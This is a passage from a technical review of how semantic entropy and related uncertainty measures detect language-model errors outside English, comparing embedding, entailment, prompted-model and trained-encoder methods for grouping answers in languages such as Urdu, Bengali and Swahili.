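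The results also varied widely between models. On capitals, AUROC was 14 to 16 points lower in Urdu than in English for the three smaller models, but only 2 points lower for LLaMA-70B. LLaMA-70B scored higher in Urdu than in English on countries (0.76 against 0.70) and official languages (0.75 against 0.64). The embedding model and threshold were the same throughout, so much of the variation must come from the answers or from how well the grouping method suits them.

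These results show only that performance can drop in languages other than English even when no entailment classifier is used. They don't rule out grouping errors, because LaBSE can also split or merge answers wrongly, and it may do so more often in Urdu than in English.

### Does detection suffer less than accuracy?

Datta and colleagues' main finding is that error detection declines much less than the models' accuracy does. On capitals in Urdu, for example, accuracy fell by 51 percentage points and the AUROC of semantic entropy by 12.

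However, accuracy can fall to zero, whereas a useless uncertainty score still has an AUROC of 0.5. It is fairer to compare how much of its advantage over guessing each measure lost. For the short-answer tasks, we can treat the accuracy of guessing as zero. The two declines are then similar for capitals in Urdu. Accuracy was 66% lower than in English, and AUROC's advantage over 0.5 fell 57%, from 0.21 to 0.09.

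The finding holds up better on the other factual tasks. On the countries task in Urdu, accuracy was 65% lower than in English, while semantic entropy lost only 26% of its advantage. On the official languages task, accuracy was 53% lower, and semantic entropy kept its full advantage. On the STEM questions in Bengali, where guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, the two losses were again similar, at 53% for accuracy and 50% for semantic entropy.

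The study's strongest results come from a different type of detector, a small classifier that uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. Datta and colleagues trained it separately for each language. They also tested a version of SelfCheckGPT that measures how well the words in the samples predict the words in the main answer, so we can compare three detectors on capitals.

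| Detector | How it compares answers | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | by embedding | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT | by wording | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Classifier on internal activations | no comparison | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The activation classifier never compares sampled answers, but its AUROC still fell by 5 to 9 points in the three South Asian languages, so at least some of the difficulty on this task does not come from grouping. Subtracting this drop from the 10 to 12 points that semantic entropy lost would not isolate the effect of grouping, because the two methods respond differently to noisy labels and the classifier was also trained on those labels.

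SelfCheckGPT's averages are less reliable. Datta and colleagues tested it on English capitals with 10, 15 and 20 samples. For the two Mistral models, its AUROC averaged only 0.58 and 0.59 across these sample counts, although it was 0.71 and 0.78 with 20 samples. For LLaMA-8B, it hardly changed with the number of samples, so comparisons using that model are more trustworthy. Semantic entropy's AUROC was stable for all three models in this check.

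With LLaMA-8B, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on capitals fell only from 0.71 in English to between 0.68 and 0.69 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, while semantic entropy's fell from 0.74 to between 0.58 and 0.62. The samples in those languages evidently still contained useful information about correctness that semantic entropy did not capture. On countries, SelfCheckGPT fell more, from 0.78 to between 0.58 and 0.67, while semantic entropy fell from 0.82 to between 0.72 and 0.76.

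One possible explanation is that LaBSE groups the names of small towns badly because they rarely appeared in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu script in its training data. Countries are fewer and their names much more common, so grouping by meaning helps. This is the best sign in the study that grouping errors matter in these languages, but nobody has checked the groups. An entailment classifier might not do better with short names either. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* reports that DeBERTa-large-MNLI misses entailments between short English answers on TriviaQA, which produces too many groups.

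### When correct answers count as wrong

Datta and colleagues marked a factual answer as correct if it contained the exact text of the reference answer, ignoring capitalization. This rule can reject a correct name because of its spelling. In Bengali, for example, the reference for Kingstown was "কিংস্টাউন" and the model wrote "কিংসটাউন", so the rule marked it wrong. A similar difference in vowels led it to reject the Hindi name for Vandalia, Illinois.

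Datta and colleagues estimated how often this happens by having a person check 50 of LLaMA-70B's answers for each factual task in each language. The table shows the share of labels that the person agreed with.

| Task | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 90% | 80% | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| Countries | 96% | 90% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Official languages | 100% | 94% | 92% | 78% | 96% |

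Apart from official languages in Bengali, agreement outside English was lowest on capitals, the task on which AUROC fell most. Most errors outside English were correct answers that the rule marked as wrong. In English, the typical error was to accept a wrong answer. For example, the rule accepted an answer that named Hancock as the seat of Houghton County, because the reference answer, "Houghton", appeared in the county's name.

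We can estimate how much these errors affect the measured AUROC. In Urdu, the rule marked 69% of LLaMA-70B's answers on capitals as wrong. Suppose 20% of all its answers were correct but marked wrong, which would be 29% of those marked wrong. If their uncertainty scores are distributed like those of other correct answers, they will score higher than an answer marked correct half the time. The measured AUROC of 0.69 then equals 0.71 × A + 0.29 × 0.5, where A is the AUROC with accurate labels, so A = 0.77.

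The next table shows the same calculation for the other languages, on the assumption that every label error was of the typical kind. For English, the typical error was a wrong answer marked as correct.

| Language | Answers marked correct | Label errors | Measured AUROC | Adjusted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| German | 74% | 20% | 0.64 | above 1 |
| Hindi | 44% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
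| Bengali | 37% | 18% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Urdu | 31% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

For this model, label errors could account for the whole gap between English and Bengali and about half of the gap between English and Hindi. But the German result exceeds 1, which is impossible for an AUROC, so at least one assumption is wrong. The audit is imprecise, since an error rate of 20% in 50 answers has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. Mislabelled answers also probably don't have the same uncertainty scores as other correct answers.

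If a model is unsure how to spell a town's name, its samples may contain several spellings. The grouping method may then split them, which raises the uncertainty score, and the string rule may mark the main answer as wrong. This would count as a success for semantic entropy, because an answer marked wrong received a high score, even though the answer was correct and the high score was a mistake. Such errors raise the measured AUROC, whereas random label errors lower it.

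Translation errors also add noise. Datta and colleagues checked 50 translated question-and-answer pairs for each task and language and found that between 80% and 96% were correct. Most of the errors were variant spellings of names, which would again make the string rule reject correct answers.

A language model judging correctness can recognise variant spellings, but its reliability also varies by language. For *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026), native speakers of six languages checked correctness labels from GPT-4.1 models. The speakers' agreement with the models, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), was between 0.75 and 0.83 in five languages but 0.65 in Japanese. Nearly all the errors in Japanese were correct answers that the models had rejected. None of the six is a low-resource language, and agreement could well be lower in Bengali or Swahili.

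### Answers in the wrong language

Datta and colleagues noticed that models often replied in English to questions in other languages, so they wrote the prompts in the target language and told the models to answer only in it. Any remaining English replies would distort the results, because the string rule compares them with a reference answer in another script.

Suppose a model answers "Kingstown" all ten times to a Bengali question whose correct answer is Kingstown. The answers form one group, so the score is correctly 0. But the string rule marks the answer as wrong because the reference is in Bengali script, and the evaluation records a confident error that better grouping could not prevent.

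If a model gives the same answer five times in English and five times in Bengali, a grouping method that can't match names across the two languages will raise the semantic entropy from 0 to 0.69. If the test marks the main answer wrong because it is in English, the method will appear to have detected an error. A test could therefore favour a classifier that works poorly in Bengali.

This problem was much more severe for BLOOMZ-mt in Kang and colleagues' study. Fewer than 3% of the recognisable texts it produced from German prompts were in German, and most were in English. Kang and colleagues removed texts in the wrong language before comparing the scores. This prevents language mixing from lowering the correlation, but the few remaining texts may not be typical of what the model writes. Removing answers in the wrong language before calculating semantic entropy would also leave some questions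 with too few samples.

### Weaker answers to begin with

If a language model has less knowledge in Urdu, it will give more wrong answers, but this does not necessarily lower the AUROC, which compares the semantic entropy of wrong and correct answers regardless of how many there are of each. The AUROC falls if the model's answers start to vary in meaning even when it is right, or if it keeps giving the same wrong answer.

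Datta and colleagues found some evidence that models are less sure in low-resource languages. They measured the entropy of the probabilities for the first token of each answer. For Mistral-24B on questions about capitals, this entropy averaged 0.33 in English and 1.76 in Urdu. If much of the extra uncertainty affects questions the model answers correctly, those questions will be harder to separate from the ones it gets wrong.

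This can't be the full explanation for every model. LLaMA-8B's first-token entropy on capitals was nearly the same in Hindi (0.46) as in English (0.45), but the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.62. First-token entropy may be a poor measure of uncertainty about the name here. The first token often covers only a fragment of a Hindi word, and several names can begin with the same fragment, so the entropy could be low even when the probability is spread across several names.

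A model's errors can still be detected well when its accuracy is low. In one of Kyriakou and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 8B answered only 18% of questions correctly in Spanish, 13% in Russian and 12% in Japanese. Yet the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer had an AUROC of 0.81, 0.79 and 0.81 for detecting errors in those languages. This measure uses a single answer, so it doesn't require grouping answers by meaning. The study did not test semantic entropy, so we can't tell whether grouping would have preserved this information.

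Consistent errors are harder to assess from published results, because average scores can't separate them from grouping errors.

### Scores with and without entailment

Another way to look for the classifier's influence is to compare an uncertainty score that uses entailment with one that doesn't, on the same answers in the same language. If entailment classifiers were much worse outside English, the entailment-based score's advantage should shrink in other languages.

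Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, compare two scores for detecting false content in 14 languages. Their dataset, PsiloQA, marks the exact words in an answer that are false. The simpler score uses only the probability of each token. The other, Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), also considers other tokens the model might have chosen, and uses an entailment classifier to check whether they would have changed the meaning.

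The measure of success is average precision, which is high when the false characters in an answer receive the highest uncertainty scores. Average precision also depends on how common errors are, so it is safer to compare the two methods within a language than one method across languages.

| Language | Token probability | CCP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 43.4 | 48.9 | +5.5 |
| Persian | 41.1 | 44.9 | +3.8 |
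| Chinese | 49.2 | 52.7 | +3.5 |
| English | 59.4 | 62.5 | +3.1 |
| Hindi | 56.8 | 59.6 | +2.9 |
| Basque | 50.8 | 51.6 | +0.9 |
| German | 30.9 | 31.2 | +0.3 |
| Swedish | 45.4 | 45.3 | −0.1 |

In the other six languages, CCP gained between 0.5 and 2.0 points. The average gain outside English was 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 in English, as we would expect if the classifier were somewhat worse in other languages. But the gains were larger in Arabic, Persian and Chinese than in English, and almost zero in German, French and Spanish, so they don't follow how well-resourced each language is.

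The tests averaged about 200 examples per language, so differences of a point or two may be noise. GPT-4o produced the labels, and people checked only a sample of the English ones. CCP uses its classifier to compare alternative words within one answer, and a classifier that does this well may still fail to recognize that two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The results are therefore weak evidence about semantic entropy, but they show that a method based on entailment can keep its advantage outside English.

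In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark of factual claims in English, French, Spanish and German. They report that current methods work better in English and attribute this to entailment models being more accurate in English. Across all four languages, CCP had an AUROC of 0.77, while three scores based only on token probabilities had about 0.73.

Dentan and colleagues did not test their explanation by replacing the classifier, so it remains a hypothesis. The language models' error rates also differed by language, with at least one false claim in 56% of English answers, 64% of French ones and 69% of German ones. To support the hypothesis, the results would have to show CCP losing more accuracy outside English than the token-based scores do on the same claims. Even then, they would cover only European languages with plenty of training data.

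### Multiple choice and reasoning in English

*Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine uncertainty methods in 22 high-, medium- and low-resource languages. The models reasoned at length before answering multiple-choice questions. When they reasoned in the language of the question, the uncertainty estimates were worse for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones. Prompting the models to reason in English, while leaving the question in its original language, closed this gap.

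Alfarano and colleagues infer that the models largely understand low-resource languages but are weak at generating text in them. This supports the view that weak generation alone can make uncertainty estimates worse. The researchers deliberately avoided language-model judges and embeddings, and a program can check a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters.

For the same reason, the experiment doesn't measure how well a classifier groups free-form answers. Multiple-choice letters don't vary in spelling or detail as those answers do. A language could have no gap on multiple-choice questions and still have a large one when the model writes its own answers.

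Reasoning in English might help with free-form questions too, but the cause would be harder to identify. If the model also gave its final answers in English, the model and the classifier would both be working in the language they handle best, so an improvement could come from better generation or better grouping. To separate the two effects, a researcher could have the model reason in English but answer in the original language, although the English reasoning might then affect how it writes names.

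### An experiment that would isolate the classifier

A direct test would use questions in English and several other languages, including some with little training data, such as Yoruba. Native speakers would check the questions and reference answers. A single language model would produce one main answer and ten samples for each question, and the researchers would save them all. Native speakers would mark the main answers as right or wrong, accepting variant spellings and recording any answers in the wrong language.

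Next, several classifiers would group the same samples. They could include an English-only DeBERTa, an XLM-R trained on English pairs, the same XLM-R trained further on translated pairs, and an encoder trained on more text in the target language. The matching rule, question format and answer order would stay the same. With discrete semantic entropy, only differences in grouping could then change the score.

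Native speakers would also group the samples without seeing the classifiers' decisions or the correctness labels, and some samples would go to more than one speaker to check agreement. Their groups would give a practical upper limit on grouping accuracy. They would also show how well semantic entropy works when the grouping is as good as people can make it, although incorrect groups can sometimes raise AUROC above that level by accident.

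Let H be the AUROC with human groups and C the AUROC with a classifier's groups. The gap between English and another language L then has two parts:

C(English) − C(L) = [H(English) − H(L)] + [(H(L) − C(L)) − (H(English) − C(English))]

The first bracket is the gap that remains when people group the answers. It reflects weaker generation, more consistent errors or harder questions. The second is the loss from using the classifier in the other language minus the loss from using it in English.

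Suppose the results were as follows:

| Language | Human groups | Classifier's groups | Loss from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Swahili | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

In this hypothetical case, the gap between the languages is 0.14 when the classifier groups the answers and 0.08 when humans group them. The difference of 0.06, a little over 40% of the original gap, comes from the classifier's poorer performance in Swahili. A better classifier could recover at most 0.09 in Swahili, which would match the result with human grouping.

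With 500 questions per language, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC near 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.023. Comparisons between classifiers would usually be more precise than this standard error suggests, because every classifier would process the same answers. Detecting a small gap between languages might take more questions, because those comparisons would be less precise. People would have to group 5,000 short answers per language, fewer than the 13,100 English answers that one annotator sorted for McCabe and colleagues.

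Researchers could also use the same data to recalculate the AUROC with labels from a string rule and from a language model, which would show how much of the measured gap depends on the labels. Another check would be to set an abstention threshold in English and count how often, with each classifier, the system would withhold a correct answer or give a wrong one in the other languages.

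## Other ways to judge whether answers mean the same

Semantic entropy requires a way to group answers by meaning, but an entailment classifier is only one option. A program can compare sentence embeddings, prompt a general-purpose language model, replace the groups with degrees of similarity, or use an encoder trained for the purpose in the target language. It can also translate the answers into English and group the translations, but this adds any translation errors. Nearly all published tests of these methods use English questions, so we mostly have to infer how they would perform in Swahili or Urdu from how they work.

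### Sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder converts each answer separately into a vector. The program then computes the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows. Two answers count as having the same meaning if their similarity is above a chosen threshold.

LaBSE, the multilingual encoder that Datta and colleagues used, comes from Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*. They first trained it to fill in missing words, and then trained it on translation pairs from a collection of 6 billion found on the web. At each step of this second stage, the encoder receives 4,096 pairs and has to match each sentence with its own translation. For a sentence x with translation y, the training minimises

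−ln [ e^(s(x,y) − m) / (e^(s(x,y) − m) + Σ e^(s(x,y′))) ]

Here s is the similarity score, the sum runs over the translations y′ of the other sentences, and m is a margin of 0.3. The margin lowers the true translation's score, so the loss is small only if x is clearly more similar to y than to the other translations.

This training needs no entailment labels, so it suits the many languages that have translated text but no labelled entailment pairs. It should also help when comparing answers in two languages, because a Swahili sentence and its English translation ought to get similar vectors.

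LaBSE covers 109 languages, but unevenly. Feng and colleagues capped the training data at 100 million translation pairs per language, and many languages had far fewer. They tested whether the encoder could find a sentence's English translation among up to 1,000 candidates per language. It succeeded 95.3% of the time in 14 major languages and 83.7% across all 112 languages in the test. It averaged about 60% in the 30 or so languages it had no training data for, and scored below 25% in seven of them.

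Grouping answers is harder than this test, which only requires the encoder to rank the correct translation above other sentences. Grouping uses a threshold, so it depends on the similarity values themselves. The hypothetical languages below show the difference.

| Language | Similarity, same meaning | Similarity, different meaning | Result with a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.60 | correct groups |
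| B | 0.70 | 0.45 | every answer in its own group |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | all answers in one group |

In all three languages, the answer with the right meaning is always the closest one, so retrieval accuracy would be perfect. Language B might have few translation pairs, so that training has not pulled equivalent sentences close together. In language C, the encoder may have learned so little about names that the rest of the sentence determines the vector. A threshold that native speakers chose for Hindi could therefore separate Yoruba answers that mean the same or group ones that don't.

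Even in English, small changes in the threshold matter. McCabe and colleagues found much less agreement with the human groups when they loosened it.

Embeddings also have trouble distinguishing names of the same type. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" share a topic, a structure and most of their words. LaBSE's training rarely required it to separate such sentences, because the other translations in a batch were mostly about something else. Feng and colleagues tried adding deliberately similar wrong translations, which are the most important examples for grouping answers, but left them out because they brought no further gain in finding translations.

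Hoche and colleagues measured this weakness in English with another general-purpose encoder. They took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each. Each altered answer contradicted its original, but the mean similarity between the two was 0.91. A threshold of 0.75 would presumably merge most of these pairs. Answers that are only names share fewer words, so they may be easier to separate, but putting the question in front of each answer makes them share words again.

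Embeddings can still do better than entailment when answers differ in form. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers to the question of which planet is third from the Sun. Three name Earth, two name Saturn and one names Mars. Embeddings with a threshold of 0.95 produced the three correct groups, while two-way entailment produced five. One Saturn answer was "It is not Earth, it's Saturn", which entails "The answer is Saturn" but does not follow from it.

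The method of Abdaljalil and colleagues raised AUROC by up to 0.09 over semantic entropy on four English datasets, but the test was biased in its favour because they used the same encoder and similarity threshold (0.95) to group answers and to check them against the reference answer. If the encoder fails to recognise a paraphrase, it can split the samples and also mark a correct answer as wrong, so the method appears to have predicted an error. They also changed the entropy formula, so the gain does not come from the grouping alone. They warn that a fixed threshold may group too many or too few answers together on other data.

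*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) also groups embeddings, but with K-medoids, an algorithm that picks one answer as the centre of each group and assigns every other answer to the nearest centre. The method tries several numbers of groups, rejects any result that contains a loose group, and looks for groups that are compact and far apart. It then computes the probability-weighted entropy in the usual way.

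They tested it with four language models on TriviaQA, SQuAD (reading comprehension), NQ-Open (search questions), SVAMP (arithmetic problems) and BioASQ (biomedicine). It had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The encoder and all five datasets are in English, so the study provides no evidence about how the method works in other languages.

The gains over semantic entropy were often small. With LLaMA-2-7B on TriviaQA, for example, AUROC was 0.801, compared with 0.784 for semantic entropy, and each figure had an uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.03. Raveendran and colleagues also tuned the limit on looseness separately for each model and dataset to maximise AUROC. This tuning may explain part of the advantage, and it requires questions with known answers. The best limit averaged 0.11 for Falcon and 0.23 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, even though both models answered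 in the same language, so one value is unlikely to suit many languages.

The method also tends to split answers into separate groups. As Raveendran and colleagues describe it, the program puts all ten answers in one group only if their vectors are practically identical, and otherwise makes at least two groups. If nine answers say "Ujerumani" and one says "Ujerumani (Germany)", the ten can't all end up in the same group. This should matter little when a model repeats the same few English words, but more when it varies the spelling or mixes languages.

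The clearest advantage of embeddings is speed. An encoder processes each answer only once, and the comparisons afterwards are simple arithmetic. With 20 answers per question, Hoche and colleagues needed 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to compare the answers using an entailment classifier and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds using an encoder.

### Asking a language model

A general-purpose language model can act as the entailment classifier. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first entails the second. A simpler option is to ask for a yes or no on whether the two answers mean the same thing, which halves the number of calls, to at most 45 for ten answers.

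A prompt can also specify which differences to ignore. For example, a developer could tell the model to treat different spellings and scripts of a name as the same, but to separate answers that add a new claim. Entailment classifiers don't take instructions like these. A prompted model may not be able to follow them in Yoruba, however, because it still has to recognise the names.

Some methods prompt a model to group all the answers at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) samples 20 answers to each question, lists them in a single prompt, and asks for one group number per answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore expressions of doubt such as "I guess" and includes an example in which two answers name Paris and one names Berlin, so the correct output is 0, 0, 1.

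This takes one call per question, and each answer belongs to exactly one group, so the inconsistent sets of three described earlier can't arise. The model can also use one answer to interpret another. For example, "Ujerumani (Germany)" in the list suggests that "Ujerumani" and "Germany" are the same country. But a single bad response spoils the groups for the whole question. The model might return too few numbers, or give different groups if the answers came in another order. A developer can check whether order matters by shuffling the list and asking again.

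The best evidence on prompted models outside English comes from *When LLMs Annotate* (Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana, 2026), which tested six models on entailment in Farsi with eight versions of the prompt. The study measured accuracy, how much the labels changed with the prompt, and how consistent the labels were within each class. The order of the premise and hypothesis in the prompt significantly affected stability. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o were more accurate and more stable than the open-weight models.

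Sensitivity to order is a particular problem for the two-way rule, because the two answers swap places between the two calls. A model influenced by which text comes first may label one direction entailment and the other neutral, and the program then separates answers that mean the same. A yes-or-no question about equivalence has the same problem, but the developer will notice it only by asking in both orders and comparing the replies.

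Neutral was also the hardest and least stable label for all six models, and a switch between neutral and entailment can move an answer to another group. Panahi and colleagues found that disagreement often indicated ambiguous or wrong labels in the benchmark, so part of the measured instability may come from pairs that people would also disagree about.

These models would probably be less stable in Swahili and Yoruba than in Farsi, which has far more text online. Newer models may be more stable, but a developer can't assume so for a given language. A simple check is to collect pairs of equivalent answers, submit each pair in both orders, and count how often the labels agree.

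Using the same model to write and group the answers adds a risk. A model with little information about a town may spell its name in several ways and then put those spellings in different groups, even though they refer to the same place. Its grouping errors would then be concentrated on the questions it has the least information about. As with other splits on hard questions, this could even raise the measured AUROC.

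In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters whether their own answers to questions about images were true. The replies were unreliable in small models and became more useful with size. Judging whether an answer is true is harder than judging whether two answers agree, so the result is only a reason for caution, especially with small models.

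In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) have a model group its own answers more cautiously. They fine-tune several adapters (small sets of extra weights for the same base model) and group two answers together only if every adapter classifies them as equivalent. This makes false matches less likely but missed matches more likely. If each of five adapters recognised 95% of equivalent pairs and their errors were independent, all five would agree on only 77% of those pairs (0.95⁵). Since the adapters share a base model, their errors probably overlap, and the real figure would be higher. More adapters won't help if the base model has never learned a name.

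### Degrees of similarity instead of groups

The methods described so far sort answers into groups. Graded measures instead treat each answer as a point in a network, with the entailment classifier's output as the strength of the link between two points. They compute uncertainty directly from these link strengths.

 *Generating with Confidence* (2023) introduced several such scores, which later studies use as baselines. The simplest averages the link strengths in both directions and measures how far they fall short of full agreement. In the form that *LUQ* (2024) gives for m answers, this degree score is

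U = 1 − (sum of all the strengths) / m²

Suppose the classifier produces these strengths for the three World Cup answers from earlier, all of which name Germany:

| | Ujerumani | Ujerumani (Germany) | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ujerumani | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ujerumani (Germany) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Germany | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |

The strengths add up to 7.2, so the score is 1 − 7.2/9 = 0.20. Full agreement would give 0, and three unconnected answers would give 0.67. With hard groups and a threshold of 0.5, semantic entropy is either 0 or 0.64, depending on which answer comes first. The degree score is the same in any order and changes little near the threshold. If one pair's strength rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a hard rule may merge two groups, but the degree score falls by only 0.004.

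A related score is a continuous version of the number of groups, computed from the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points are connected. For the matrix above, the score is about 1.3. A third score, eccentricity, uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors to assign coordinates to the answers and measures how far they lie from their centre.

*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) extends semantic entropy itself in this way. In the version that McCabe and colleagues describe, each direction of a pair adds 1 to the link for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. If W is the matrix of links and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the method computes

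L = D − W and K = e^(−tL), with t = 0.3

K describes how heat would spread through the network in a short time. Heat flows easily between closely linked answers, so they count almost as one answer, while unlinked answers stay separate. The program divides the eigenvalues of K by their sum, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities, and computes their entropy.

The table applies this to ten answers, comparing a classifier that gives the right labels with one that overuses the neutral label, as XLM-R tended to do outside English.

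| True meanings | Classifier's labels | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| all the same | entailment for every pair | 0 | 0.15 |
| all the same | neutral for every pair | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| two groups of five | entailment within groups, contradiction between them | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| two groups of five | entailment within groups, neutral between them | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The graded score in the second row is well below its maximum of 2.30, but almost as high as for a model that splits its answers evenly between two contradictory ones. If the classifier labelled every pair neutral on every question, all the scores would be 1.30 and the AUROC would be 0.5, as with hard groups. Grading softens borderline decisions, but it can't recover information missing from the classifier's labels.

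In the last two rows, confusing contradiction with neutral more than halves the score, though it would make no difference to semantic entropy under the strict two-way rule. Seifi and colleagues avoid this weakness by counting only the directions labelled entailment, but in their version the second row would score the full 2.30.

Scores that use the classifier's probabilities also depend on those probabilities being informative. An overconfident classifier gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the scores behave much like those based on hard groups. Ogunade found that XLM-R-large was strongly overconfident in African languages.

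In English, how much grading helps varies between studies. Seifi and colleagues used the same ten samples and the same entailment judge for both methods, and measured an average AUROC of 0.74 for kernel language entropy and 0.71 for semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 methods and placed kernel language entropy and the eigenvalue score in the top three, with semantic entropy seventh or lower. But when Raveendran and colleagues tested Falcon and LLaMA-2-7B, kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy on only two of ten combinations of model and dataset.

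### Training an encoder on sampled answers

If existing components compare answers badly, a developer can train a new one on the kind of answers it will compare. Hoche and colleagues did this in English without asking anyone to label pairs. They sampled several answers to each NQ-Open question from Llama-3.1-8B and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, mark each answer as correct or incorrect. For training, they treated two correct answers to the same question as having the same meaning, and a correct and an incorrect answer as having different meanings.

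They then fine-tuned an encoder on sets of three: a correct answer a, another correct answer p, and an incorrect answer n. The training minimises

max(0, s(a,n) − s(a,p) + 0.2)

The loss is zero once a is more similar to p than to n by at least 0.2. Since n answers the same question, often in the same form, the encoder has to learn which words express the fact. LaBSE's training left out similar wrong examples like n. The encoder also receives the question with each answer, which raised the average AUROC of one score from 0.742 to 0.759.

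Hoche and colleagues tried both comparison methods with both kinds of score, so we can weigh the benefit of better comparisons against that of grading. The table gives the average AUROC over 18 combinations of model and dataset.

| Comparison method | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 0.610 | 0.677 |
| Trained encoder | 0.726 | 0.756 |

Grading alone added 0.07 and better comparisons alone added 0.12. On the short factual questions of TriviaQA, the trained encoder raised semantic entropy's score from 0.58 to 0.84. The starting score of 0.58 is oddly low. Raveendran and colleagues measured 0.78 to 0.79 on TriviaQA with Falcon and LLaMA-2-7B, and Kuhn and colleagues measured 0.83 with their largest model, so the encoder may add less to a stronger baseline.

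To repeat this in Swahili, a developer would need Swahili questions with reference answers, an encoder trained on plenty of Swahili text, and a reliable way to mark answers. The amount of labelling is manageable. If four of the ten answers to a question are correct, the ten answers yield 6 pairs with the same meaning and 24 with different meanings. At that rate, marking 5,000 answers to 500 questions would produce 3,000 pairs with the same meaning and 12,000 with different meanings.

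The marking has to be accurate, because the encoder will learn any mistakes in it. If a string rule rejects a correct name for its spelling, as happened with Kingstown in Bengali, training will push two spellings of the same town apart. The encoder would then split those answers more reliably than before. Marking by native speakers, or by a language model that they have checked, would be safer than a string rule.

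The recipe also works only for questions whose correct answers all mean the same, which excludes questions such as "Name a continent". And it provides no pairs of two wrong answers, since the marks don't show whether those mean the same. Hoche and colleagues report that their encoder still groups identical wrong answers in English, but it would have to do this much more often in a low-resource language. If sampled answers were right as often as the main answers in Datta and colleagues' test on capitals, at least 55% of pairs in Urdu would be two wrong answers, compared with at least 5% in English. A developer could fill this gap by having native speakers label some pairs of wrong answers.

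### Comparing the options

The table gives the number of calls for ten answers to one question. A call to a large language model takes much more compute than a pass through a small encoder.

| Method | Language coverage | Calls per question | Evidence outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual entailment classifier | about 100 languages, with very uneven accuracy | 18 to 90 | benchmark accuracy in many languages |
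| LaBSE with a threshold | 109 languages, with uneven training data | 10 | AUROC in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu; nobody checked the groups |
| Embedding semantic entropy | English encoder | 10 | none; English tests only |
| Language model, entailment in both directions | depends on the model | 18 to 90 | entailment benchmark in Farsi |
| Language model, yes-or-no question | depends on the model | 9 to 45 | none in the studies above |
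| Language model, all answers at once | depends on the model | 1 | none in the studies above |
| Kernel and graph scores | same as the classifier | 90 | none in the studies above |
| Encoder trained on sampled answers | languages in its training data | 10 | none; English tests only |

Kernel and graph scores always need all 90 calls because they use every pair in both directions.

A developer who has no labelled answers in the target language can still look for errors by running two of these methods on the same samples and comparing how they group the answers. LaBSE and a prompted language model are a sensible pair, since they were trained on different data and tend to make different mistakes. A native speaker can start with the questions where the groups differ, because at least one method is wrong there. The speaker should also check a random sample of the questions where the groups agree,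 since both methods may have missed the same rare name.
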